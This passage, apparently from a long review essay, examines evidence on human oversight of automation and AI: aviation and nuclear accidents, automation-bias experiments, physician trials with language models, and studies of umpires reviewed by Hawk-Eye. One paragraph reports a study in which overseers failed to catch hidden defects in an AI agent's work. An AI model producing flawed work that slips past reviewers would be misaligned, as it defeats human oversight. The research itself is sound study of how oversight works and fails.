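More seriously, the two figures in the top row measure different things. The accident figure counts flights on which somebody made an error, while the figure for safe flights counts those on which pilots dealt with a malfunction. The table leaves out the errors pilots make on flights that land safely, so nobody can tell from it how much an error raises the risk of a crash. If people made some error on 80% of safe flights too, finding one in 80% of accidents would be no evidence that errors cause accidents.

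It is also unclear what would have happened without the pilots, because that depends on the aircraft. Almost every flight of a present-day airliner would crash without them, but those who want to remove pilots have in mind an aircraft that handles malfunctions by itself. The table is most useful for working out how well that aircraft would have to perform. Suppose the new aircraft avoided all 310 of the accidents involving human error and did no worse on the other 78, but crashed in one in 100,000 of the malfunctions that pilots now manage. That would add 488 accidents, more than the 310 it avoided, so flying would be more dangerous. Designers who know only the 80% figure would have no reason to check how well the aircraft handles those malfunctions.

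Barshi adds that a design meant to protect a system from error-prone people can take away their means of intervening, and that a "safety pilot" who acts only in rare emergencies is being set up to fail. Here Barshi repeats Bainbridge's argument and gives a rough estimate of what is at stake.

### Leveson's reply

Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor who has worked in safety engineering for 40 years, rejects the contrast between Safety-I and Safety-II. In *Safety III* (2020), she calls Safety-I a straw man because she has met almost nobody who practises it. Hollnagel says engineers believe that designers can foresee everything that might go wrong. Leveson replies that engineers talk constantly about "unknown unknowns" and would have no reason to assess risk if they believed they had foreseen everything. She regards Safety-II as "a giant step backward" because it concentrates on operators' behaviour,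 as do industries that have many accidents and blame their operators for them. She argues that flexibility and resilience have to be built into the system as a whole.

Leveson is probably right that Hollnagel's description is unfair to the best safety engineers. But Holbrook, like Read and colleagues, reports people using error figures to argue for removing operators, so the attitude Hollnagel describes does exist.

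Her most important point for human oversight is that many designers and engineering standards expect human operators to detect and correct hardware and software faults. This assumption is the opposite of the view that operators are error-prone, but it can weaken oversight just as badly. Designers who think operators are useless may give them no controls, while those who take operators' competence for granted may give them controls but no help in using them.

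### When the automation had bad data

Aviation and nuclear power have well-documented examples of both good and bad interventions. Four famous accidents can't give an error rate, because they were chosen for how they ended and leave out flights on which a crew quietly dealt with the same fault. A different four would leave a different impression. These accidents are useful for studying in detail how a human check worked or failed, and what engineers and regulators did next.

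Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft was a new Boeing 737 MAX 8, which had an automatic system called MCAS that could push the nose down. MCAS relied on a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, because a wing stalls if that angle gets too steep. KNKT, the Indonesian accident investigator, found in its *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) that the system's only source of data was a single faulty sensor, and that the existence of MCAS had not been disclosed. Karmini and Mason (2019) report in *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* that the investigators also blamed maintenance and training.

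The web page *Lion Air Flight 610* quotes the investigators as saying that Boeing assumed pilots would recognise the problem immediately and override it, and that this would "not require exceptional piloting skill or strength". Near the end of the flight, the first officer was pulling on the control column with a force of 103 pounds. Hollnagel and Dekker add that Boeing had insisted that pilots moving from earlier 737s needed no extra training, and that the hidden software was meant to make the new aircraft handle like the old ones. Boeing therefore relied on pilots as overseers while denying them the knowledge they needed, which is the mistake Leveson describes. A low opinion of pilots does not explain that mistake.

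The same aircraft had similar trouble on its previous flight, and that crew landed it. If the aircraft had not crashed on the next flight, few people would have heard about the earlier one, which would be among the 48.8 million in Barshi's table. But the crew's entry in the defect log was incomplete, and the fault went unrepaired. Because the same people saved one flight and contributed to the loss of the next, it is hard to count them simply as a hazard or as a resource.

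After the Lion Air crash and a second MAX crash in Ethiopia in March 2019, Boeing revised the crew manuals and training and changed MCAS itself. The system now turns on only if both angle sensors agree, and it activates only once in response to a false reading. Pilots can now always override it with the control column.

Ten years earlier, on 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth as Qantas flight 72 had also pitched nose-down because of bad data. The investigation report, ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), explains how this happened despite considerable redundancy in the design. Three separate units measured the angle of the wing to the air, and the flight computers compared their readings. If one of the two main readings strayed from the others, the computers ignored it and used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. One unit began to send brief false spikes, and the method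 could not handle spikes 1.2 seconds apart. Peer review, a safety assessment and simulations in the early 1990s had all missed this designer's error, which went unnoticed for years.

The command to pitch down lasted less than two seconds. The dive threw almost everyone without a seat belt against the ceiling and injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. Meanwhile, the pilots were receiving a stream of mostly false warnings. They returned to their cruising height, went through a second, milder dive, and landed at the nearest suitable airfield 50 minutes after the first dive. The Australian investigators called their response "timely and appropriate".

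The crew performed well, but that doesn't show they saved 315 lives. The investigators thought it very unlikely that the flaw could have caused anything worse. They also found no other case of it affecting an aircraft's path in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister model. If human pilots are worth having because they deal with unforeseen faults, one fault this rare adds very little to the argument, because the argument depends on how many different rare faults there are.

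Airbus first gave crews a procedure for the fault, then redesigned the calculation so that the same dive could not happen again. The maker of the faulty unit improved the unit's ability to detect such errors. The pilots were most useful before anyone knew about the flaw. Once it was known, removing it was better than relying on every future crew to recover from it.

### When people overruled a correct system

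On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided above Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard. Both aircraft carried TCAS, a device that detects nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend. When two aircraft with TCAS are on course to collide, the devices coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

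BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigator, reconstructs the last minute before the collision. The air traffic controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and, 43 seconds before the collision, told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's captain complied, but the Tupolev's crew had already begun to descend and continued. The TCAS instructions were correct, and the crew's decision to override them was a spoiled decision that ended in the collision.

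But the Tupolev's crew had reasons to follow the controller rather than TCAS. Their operating manual called air traffic control the basic system for avoiding collisions and described TCAS as an aid when there was no contact with a controller, although another paragraph forbade manoeuvring against TCAS. The controller repeated his instruction to descend and told them that the other aircraft was at their two o'clock when it was at their ten o'clock. RVS's *Tu154M and B757, midair collision, near Überlingen, Lake Constance, Germany, July 2002* suggests that this error may have led the captain to believe there was a third aircraft that TCAS was not showing. One copilot, who had no assigned duties on the flight, pointed out twice that TCAS was telling them to climb.

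The controller was working alone at two desks while his colleague rested, a practice that his managers had tolerated for years. Technicians had put the radar into a reduced mode, which removed a visual alert that would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to warn Zurich, but could not get a telephone connection. The BFU lists two immediate causes, the late instruction and the Tupolev's descent, as well as systemic causes that include contradictory rules on TCAS and the staffing at night. If the investigators had stopped at the immediate causes, they would have classified the accident as "human error" without finding out why the crew trusted the wrong instruction.

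Three months after the collision, the BFU recommended that international rules require pilots to follow TCAS whatever a controller tells them, unless doing so would be too dangerous. It reasoned, as quoted by FlightGlobal, that the design of TCAS allows only one response to its instruction, which is to follow it. The recommendation takes a decision away from people, but it looks justified. TCAS coordinates the two aircraft's manoeuvres, so a crew that follows its own judgement instead also defeats the other crew's attempt to escape. With 35 seconds left, neither the pilots nor the controller could find out what the other aircraft had been told. The BFU also asked for at least two controllers on duty at all times and a data link to show controllers what TCAS had told each crew, so it was not recommending a smaller role for people in general.

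On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let out coolant. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the emergency cooling system started as designed, but the operators cut its flow to a trickle, and by the time anyone understood the problem the reactor was beyond repair. If the operators had left the automatic system alone, the incident would have been minor. Part of the core melted, although the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* says the small releases of radiation had no detectable effect on anyone's health.

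The operators' reasons are easy to miss here too. A light on the control panel showed that the valve had received a signal to close, and they took this to mean that it had closed. The instruments also appeared to show too much water in the system, and the operators had learned in training to avoid overfilling it. They had no direct measurement of the water covering the core.

Time's *Human error is to blame* took its headline from the verdict of the NRC's first inquiry into the Three Mile Island accident. A presidential commission under John Kemeny agreed that the equipment would have coped "except for human failures", but it did not attribute those failures to the operators alone. It criticised the industry and the NRC for playing down the human element in nuclear power, and found serious shortcomings in operator training. A further NRC study examined how far the control room, training and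 emergency procedures had caused the operators' errors.

Three Mile Island is about as strong a case of harmful human intervention as the records contain, and the NRC responded by demanding more of operators. From August 1980, NRC's *Task I.A.2* required applicants for a control room licence to spend three months on shift as an extra person. Training had to cover heat transfer, fluid flow and thermodynamics, and how to use the plant's systems once the core was badly damaged. These requirements were meant to make the next crew better able to tell when the automatic system was right.

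## Experiments on people supervising automation

Accident records can show how a human check failed on one occasion, but not how often such checks fail. Experimenters can measure that by making a machine fail on purpose in front of many people and counting how many notice. In the best-known experiments of this kind, from the 1990s, Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues studied pilots and students who flew simulators with automated aids.

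Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it, or despite seeing evidence against it.

### Simulated flights

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots who were used to computerised cockpits (*Automation bias*, 1998). Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. At one point the alert system falsely reported an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine, although the experimenters had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators would also show a real fire.

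Shutting down the engine was a defensible response to the alarm, since an airliner can fly on its remaining engines and a real fire could destroy the plane. But the pilots could have checked the other indicators, and they acted as if the message alone proved there was a fire.

That experiment can't show whether the pilots would have done better without the aid. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a study that compared people with and without one. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of them also had an aid that announced when a gauge or marker needed a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always right. Across 100 events,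 the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events, so they noticed 97% of them. Students with the aid missed 2.44 and noticed 59% (Skitka's discussion gives 65%, which doesn't match the average). They also followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen.

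The students with the aid got more right overall, though people usually remember these figures instead. The table shows the average number of correct responses. The last column shows what a student would have scored by just obeying the aid, and the 6.0 is the total minus the other results.

| Type of event | Events | No aid | With aid | Obeying the aid every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid was right | 88 | 71.9 | 83.0 | 88 |
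| Aid was silent | 6 | 5.8 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Aid was wrong | 6 | 6.0 | 2.1 | 0 |
| All events | 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 | 88 |

With the aid, the students gave about six fewer correct responses on the 12 events where it failed and about 11 more on the rest. As overseers, they corrected about 5.6 of the aid's 12 failures but got about 5.0 of the other events wrong, so they finished less than one event ahead of someone who always followed it. If the events on which the aid fails are the dangerous ones, the 5.6 corrections may matter more than the 5.0 errors, but the fall from 97% to 59% in noticing unannounced events could also outweigh the higher total with the aid.

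### Where the attention goes

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey offered the most influential explanation in a 2010 review of research on complacency, which means checking an automated process too little because people expect it to work. They argued that complacency and automation bias both result largely from how people divide their attention. Someone with several tasks finds that checking the automation almost never reveals a problem, while the other tasks go badly whenever they are neglected. The person therefore shifts attention to the other tasks and isn't watching when the automation fails.

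In the experiments reviewed, people missed many failures when they monitored automation alongside other tasks, but far fewer when monitoring was their only job. They also missed more failures when the automation had been consistently reliable than when its reliability had varied. Experts showed the same pattern as novices, and ordinary practice did not remove it. Exposing people to failures during training made them check the automation more, but did not fully prevent them from missing failures.

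Bainbridge worried that too little happens during monitoring to hold a person's attention. Parasuraman and Manzey's explanation fits a busier job, where the operator has too much else to do. A hospital or control room could have either problem at different times of day, and the remedies differ, since extra tasks may help a bored operator but will not help a busy one.

It is reasonable to give less attention to a system that rarely fails. Whether an operator was complacent depends on how much they should have checked, given their other tasks. Experiments often leave this unspecified and count every missed failure as the operator's fault.

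### People and AI against the better of the two

Grove's review of experts and formulas could not show whether experts improve on a formula by overriding it selectively. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled experiments that can show this. The 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, measured how well people and AI systems performed separately and together, and yielded 370 effect sizes. The AI systems were much weaker than those of late 2026, so the averages are best treated as historical, but the pattern behind them may last longer.

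On average, pairs of a person and an AI system did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores, so the pairs were about a quarter of a standard deviation behind. The pairs did much better than people working alone, though (g = 0.64). Having an AI system usually helped a person, but AI systems often did no better when a person was added.

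A person and an AI working together beat either one alone when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54). One group of researchers found both patterns using the same interface and pool of participants. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 90%.

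Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but the design of the experiments may also contribute. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. If that person is worse at the task than the AI, many of their departures from its answer will be mistakes, even if they are sensible about when to depart from it.

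This is probably the most uncomfortable finding in the experimental literature for human oversight. As AI systems improve, they will outperform people at more tasks, and those are the tasks where human-AI pairs did worse than the better of the two alone. Still, the average is a poor guide to a particular hospital or office, because nearly all the variation between the results (97.7%) reflected real differences between the experiments rather than chance. The comparison is also demanding, because an organisation choosing a system often doesn't know in advance which option will turn out better.

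Gaube and colleagues distinguish three aims of oversight: taking over when a system reaches its limits, detecting its errors, and achieving better results together than either the person or the system would alone. The last is the hardest, and average accuracy is a poor measure of how well a person does the other two.

### Doctors and wrong advice

Many of the recent experiments have been in medicine. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. After answering alone, each physician saw an AI system's answer with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians changed 110 of their 736 answers from wrong to right and 23 from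 right to wrong.

This was a clear success for the physicians, but the same counts show that they did less well as overseers of the AI. The AI's answer was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians corrected 31 of the AI's 92 wrong answers, but ended with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases where the AI was right. Accepting every AI answer would therefore have been about five percentage points more accurate. The physicians' check would break even only if missing a wrong AI answer were about 2.2 times as harmful as rejecting a correct one.

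In 61 of the 67 spoiled decisions, the physicians kept their own wrong first answer after seeing the AI's right one. They gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one in only 17 cases. Distrust of good advice therefore led to more wrong answers than automation bias did. This gives some support to Himmelreich's claim that people defer to AI too little when its advice would help them. But the questions came from exam-style collections, with no patient present, so the physicians could not know anything relevant that the AI had not been told.

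When the AI was wrong and the physician had first answered correctly, physicians who saw no support for the AI's answer in the cited sources kept their own in 23 of 25 cases, compared with only 8 of 23 for physicians who thought a source supported the AI. The numbers are small, and the physicians judged the support themselves, so some may have seen support because they already found the AI's answer convincing. It would still be unwise to assume that adding citations protects reviewers from the AI's errors.

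*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan that tested whether training protects doctors from being misled by AI errors. The 44 physicians had all taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those with unaltered advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points.

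Bad advice clearly made the physicians less accurate, but they did not follow it blindly. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. If they matched the other group on the three cases with sound advice, they must have been right on about 62% of the cases with flawed advice. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether physicians with partly flawed advice did worse than they would have alone.

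*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers rated 19.8% of mammograms correctly and very experienced readers 45.5%, compared with about 80% for both groups when it was right. These figures don't show how the radiologists performed without AI, so part of the gap may come from correct suggestions helping them. The researchers also made the first ten suggestions correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong. A radiology department would presumably stop using software it knew was wrong that often.

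Experience protected readers more in a 2025 study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. When the AI marked aneurysms that weren't there, inexperienced readers rated only 23% of the scans as unremarkable, down from 63% without AI. The very experienced readers stayed at 63%. But only nine people took part in the study.

A 2026 randomised trial in lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, is at the other extreme. The AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations. Pathologists were less accurate with the AI's help in 32 observations (0.6% of the total), and 12 of these (0.2% of the total) met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. The AI's help improved accuracy more often than it reduced it.

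Trials of chatbots that help doctors reason through a case have mostly tested whether the doctors improve. The first well-known trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), studied physicians in family, internal and emergency medicine. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 did well by itself. In a later trial on managing patients' care, GPT-4 raised physicians' scores but made them slower. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, some physicians consulted an AI before forming their own opinion and others afterwards. Both groups did better than physicians with ordinary resources, but the trial did not show that either did better than the AI alone.

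### What changes the error rate

A system that fails less often gives people fewer chances to be misled. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 experiment in reading X-rays, found that accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI's feedback was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same whatever the AI's error rate, feedback would help overall as long as it was right more than about 26% of the time (4.8 ÷ 18.2). For students, who gained 13.0 points from right feedback and lost 9.6 from wrong feedback, the threshold would be about 42%. But the attention account predicts that the effects would change, because people check less as failures become rarer, which makes each remaining failure more likely to get through.

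**Warnings, training and a second person.** Skitka tested several remedies on 144 students, who flew alone or in pairs. On average they missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. Adding a second crew member made no significant difference to either figure, perhaps because the copilot also had multiplication problems to do. Putting the word "Verify" next to each instruction didn't help, and neither did telling students that they must verify. Explaining the two kinds of error, and how to prevent them, reduced the wrong instructions that students followed from 3.84 to 2.59, or by about a third, but didn't reduce the number of events they missed. This is some evidence for the AI Act's requirement that providers help overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but it suggests that awareness helps people more with rejecting wrong instructions than with noticing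 unannounced events, because an instruction gives them something to question.

**Accountability.** Mosier's team told some pilots that they would be accountable for their performance, and this had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Feeling responsible might make people careful, or careful people might feel responsible. In Skitka's first experiment, students who felt more strongly that the aid had relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds. An employer who simply tells reviewers they are responsible is probably repeating what had no significant effect on Mosier's pilots.

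In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people given AI advice were less willing to admit that they didn't know an answer, even when the advice was wrong and the experimenters paid them for accuracy. An overseer who won't admit uncertainty is less likely to pass a case to someone who knows more.

**Deciding first.** One way to stop people from anchoring on a machine's answer is to make them commit to their own first. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), such "cognitive forcing" has reduced automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations have. But in an experiment where 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three versions of it failed. The physicians in Chanda's study also decided first, and they still gave up 17 of the 48 right answers that the AI contradicted. They also kept many of their wrong answers. Committing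 to an answer may make people defend it even when it is wrong.

**Ease of checking.** *AI Watchdog* also describes five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem independently. This may be why Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference on average. Many explanations describe why the system gave an answer without making that answer easier to check. The citations in Chanda's study made it easy to check whether a source seemed to agree with the AI, which is different from checking whether the AI was right about the case.

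People can also do a lot of checking without testing the thing that matters. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised an AI agent whose work contained hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a defect. Their success at finding defects varied greatly from task to task, while their confidence hardly changed. They needed to know which test would separate good work from bad. A design that only keeps overseers busy would not have helped them, because they were already active.

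Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave experts in computer science and psychology 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every one and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to look for the AI's characteristic mistakes or concentrate on borderline marks, and they asked for clearer responsibilities and more insight into how the AI decided. The workshops were small and did not measure whether these changes would help people catch more errors. Still, looking where errors are likely is a sensible approach when time is so short.

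### Bad monitors or bad judges?

Skitka's comparison is the best reason not to conclude from these experiments that human judgement is generally poor. Both groups of students monitored the same gauges for the same six events while doing the same joystick task. The group without the aid noticed nearly all of the events, while the group with it missed 41%. A general inability to read gauges can't explain that difference, so the aid must have changed what the students attended to. The experiments show that people monitor badly when a usually reliable machine detects events for them, especially if they have other work to do.

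Human errors are harder to excuse in the experiments where people make the final choice. The physicians in Chanda's study were neither bored nor overloaded with gauges, and they could see the AI's answer and its sources, but they still rejected enough good advice to score lower than the AI. This is fair evidence that giving a person the final say lowers accuracy on questions where the AI is more accurate and the person has no private information. It does not apply to cases where the reviewer has examined the patient or spoken to the claimant, because the experimenters removed that advantage when they wrote the questions.

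Experimenters also choose how often the machine fails. The machine was wrong in half of the cases in Pakistan's altered set, in 12% of Skitka's events and in about 2% of the lung observations. Researchers often need many failures to get enough data. A real reviewer who met that many would probably learn to distrust the system, and one who met a single failure a month might check less than anyone in a laboratory. The artificial rates could therefore make people look worse or better than they would be at work.

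In some ways, the laboratory task was easier than real oversight. Skitka's students knew that their gauges were always right, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island had misleading instruments. Anyone who defends human overseers on the grounds that experiments are artificial has to accept this too.

Nearly all of these experiments also divided the work the same way, with the machine producing a complete answer and the person accepting or changing it. Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. On average, those pairs did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.22), but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the advantage could easily be chance.

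## Experiments on what people do when human error is pointed out

In the experiments on supervising automation, participants often learned that the machine could fail, but experimenters rarely told them how often people fail. Someone who is told that human judgement is poor, or shown that their own is, might check the machine's output more carefully or might defer to it. Designers may also react differently from overseers, because they decide whether anyone can intervene at all, not just whether to intervene in one case.

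### Self-confidence and trust

Older research suggests that people take over from a machine when their confidence in themselves exceeds their trust in it. Lee's 1992 thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, tested this with a simulated pasteurisation plant that operators could run by hand or with three automatic controllers. The operators rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in their own control. A model based on these ratings and each operator's general leaning for or against automation accounted for 61% to 87% of the variation in how much they used the controllers.

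The pattern has held up in newer tasks. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, ran three experiments in which people managed a warehouse or looked for hostile ships. Participants whose trust in the automation was high relative to their self-confidence used it more. Task difficulty had a less consistent effect.

If self-confidence drives intervention, convincing overseers that people are error-prone should make them intervene less. That would prevent some harmful interventions but also some useful ones. Lee and Patton measured self-confidence but didn't tell anyone about human error, so their results can't show whether such a message would reduce intervention, or which interventions it would prevent.

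A general warning about human error may not change much. In 1986 the psychologist Hal Arkes and his colleagues asked people to judge from report cards which students had earned honours, and gave them a simple rule that was right 70% of the time. They told some participants that most people can't do better than 70% and that those who try do a lot worse. Most people still departed from the rule and scored lower than if they had followed it. In later experiments by Sieck and Arkes, people classified prospective jurors and could consult an equation that was right 77% of the time. They seldom looked at it and were very overconfident. Neither telling them how their judgements had turned out nor giving them basic feedback on how well their confidence matched their accuracy helped. Only a more elaborate version of that feedback reduced their overconfidence and made them rely more on the equation,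 which improved their judgements.

### Showing people their own mistakes

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested more personal feedback on 249 people who were answering multiple-choice logic questions. Each person answered alone, saw an AI's answer, and could then change their own. They did six questions, then four practice questions, then another six. The AI was right on four questions in each set of six. After each set, participants estimated how many they had got right.

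People who overestimated their score in the first set had switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, compared with 53% for those who estimated correctly. The overestimators' accuracy was 45%, so they would have done much better by accepting every answer from the AI. The grouping exaggerates how much overconfidence seems to make people reject advice, because people who reject good advice get lower scores, which makes the same estimate more likely to be an overestimate.

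About half of the participants did the practice questions as a tutorial that showed them the right answer whenever they chose a wrong one and explained why theirs was wrong. He et al. looked at the 87 people in this group who had misjudged their first score. Their estimates were off by an average of 1.67 questions before the tutorial and 1.14 after it. Accuracy rose from 46% to 51% among those who had overestimated themselves, a change that could be chance, and fell from 73% to 55% among those who had underestimated themselves.

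The figures are weak evidence that the tutorial caused that fall, which would be worrying because it would mean that pointing out mistakes harms people who were doing well. People who do unusually well on six questions are likely to have underestimated their score, and they will usually do less well on the next six whatever happens in between. The reverse is true of people who do unusually badly. Both groups ended up near the overall average of 57%, as one would expect if luck explained much of the difference between them. The improvement in self-assessment has the same problem, since the analysis left out everyone whose first estimate was exactly right.

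The researchers assigned people to the tutorial at random, so comparing those who had it with those who did not avoids this problem. The tutorial made no significant difference to accuracy or reliance on the second set of questions. It showed people the AI's mistakes as well as their own, because the AI was wrong on two of the four practice questions. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that seeing their own mistakes makes people better overseers, and not much more reason to think that it makes them worse.

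### Umpires whose calls became reviewable

Tennis is a rare case of a machine pointing out professionals' errors in public. From 2006, players at many tournaments could challenge an official's line call. Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs where the ball landed, then showed the result on a stadium screen and overturned the call if it was wrong. The person decides first and the machine checks, which is the reverse of the usual arrangement for AI oversight.

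*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compares the officials' first calls in 109 men's singles matches without review and 589 with it. This was possible because Hawk-Eye was recording where balls landed at some tournaments before players could challenge calls. The table gives errors per 100 calls for balls that landed within 100 mm of a line, before statistical adjustment.

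| | Out balls called "in" | In balls called "out" | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without review | 5.6 | 8.3 | 13.9 |
| With review, first calls | 6.2 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| With review, after challenges | 4.1 | 4.9 | 9.0 |

Officials showed no overall sign of becoming careless once a machine could correct them. After adjustment for the difficulty of the calls and the type of match, the error rate for first calls was 1.1 percentage points lower with review, which is not a statistically significant difference. The error rate did rise for the hardest calls. On serves that landed within 20 mm of a line, it rose by 7.3 percentage points, from about 32%.

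The clearer change was in the kind of error officials made. Mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points for balls that landed up to 20 mm out, while mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 percentage points for balls up to 20 mm in. This is probably because mistaken "out" calls are harder to correct. When Hawk-Eye overturns an "in" call during a rally, it settles who won the point. An "out" call stops play, so if it was wrong, the umpire must decide whether to replay the point or award it, and the players may dispute that decision too. Within matches, officials also tended to avoid repeating the kind of error Hawk-Eye had just exposed, and they adjusted more after a mistaken "out" call.

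Tournaments did not adopt the review system at random. When Almog and colleagues looked only at tournaments they had observed both with and without review, the shift was smaller and could have been due to chance. Broadcasters could already show Hawk-Eye replays before tournaments adopted review, so officials' mistakes weren't entirely private. The study also can't separate the effects of embarrassment from those of learning.

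Both kinds of error were rarer after challenges than they had been without review. On these figures, then, review improved the calls whichever kind of error matters more, leaving aside the cost of review. But mistaken "in" calls fell by less than they would have if officials had kept calling as before.

People who oversee AI could face a similar imbalance. If a hospital investigates every case where a doctor wrongly overruled the AI, but never looks for AI errors that doctors let through, doctors have a reason to accept doubtful outputs. They might make no more errors in total, but more of those errors would be missed AI errors, which are often more dangerous.

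### Being seen to follow a machine

Fear of being judged can also lead people to rely on AI too little. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) presents a theoretical model in which people are reluctant to follow an algorithm because doing so conveys information about them to others. For example, a worker who always accepts the AI's answer might seem to contribute nothing.

In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, Almog (2025) tested whether such worries matter even when no money depends on them. The experiment had 220 people sort 50 blurred images into categories such as "bear" and "truck". After each choice, they saw the answer of an AI they knew was 85% accurate, and they could switch to it. At the end, everyone had a short video call to learn whether they had won a bonus, which depended only on accuracy. Half also knew that the researcher on the call would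 tell them how often they had switched to the AI's answer, compared with the average participant.

The people who expected this comparison switched in 4.5 percentage points fewer rounds, down from 44%, and their accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.2%. Almog calculates that where they rejected the AI because of the call, their own answers were right only about a quarter of the time:

(4.5 × 0.85 − 2.7) ÷ 4.5 ≈ 0.25

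Participants made most of these decisions worse, even though they had a financial reason not to. The effect is modest, but the person judging them was a stranger they would probably never meet again, and a colleague or manager might have more influence.

The experiment did not tell participants that people are error-prone, so we can only guess how that message would interact with image concerns. It might make deferring to AI respectable, which would reduce the pressure to look independent. It might also make reviewers anxious to prove they are still needed, and lead them to override the AI more. An employer who tracks how often reviewers agree with the AI could get either result, depending on whether reviewers think a high agreement rate looks sensible or lazy.

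### People who decide who has the last word

There is much less evidence about designers. They often have human error in mind, and Skitka notes that many workplaces introduced automated decision aids with the explicit goal of reducing it. However, a stated goal does not show whether pointing out human error changes what designers do.

*Aversion to Hiring Algorithms* (Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler, 2022) comes closest to a test. Online participants acted as managers and made 20 hiring decisions, each between two workers, based on the workers' gender and scores on two tasks. They earned money if the worker they hired did better than the other on a third task. They then chose whether to let an algorithm make the decisions instead. The algorithm picked the better worker 67% of the time and the managers 56%, although nobody told the managers this.

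Without feedback, 34.1% of managers delegated the decisions to the algorithm. Among managers who first learned how many of their 20 choices had been right and whether they had been overconfident, 49.8% delegated. The increase came from managers who were better off delegating. Explaining how the algorithm worked made no significant difference.

This is good evidence that showing people their own errors can make them give up the final say. Doing so improved the decisions in this case, because the algorithm was more accurate and the managers had no private information about the workers. Even so, about half of the managers kept the decisions. Their feedback covered only their own accuracy, so a manager who had got 11 out of 20 right still had to guess whether the algorithm would do better.

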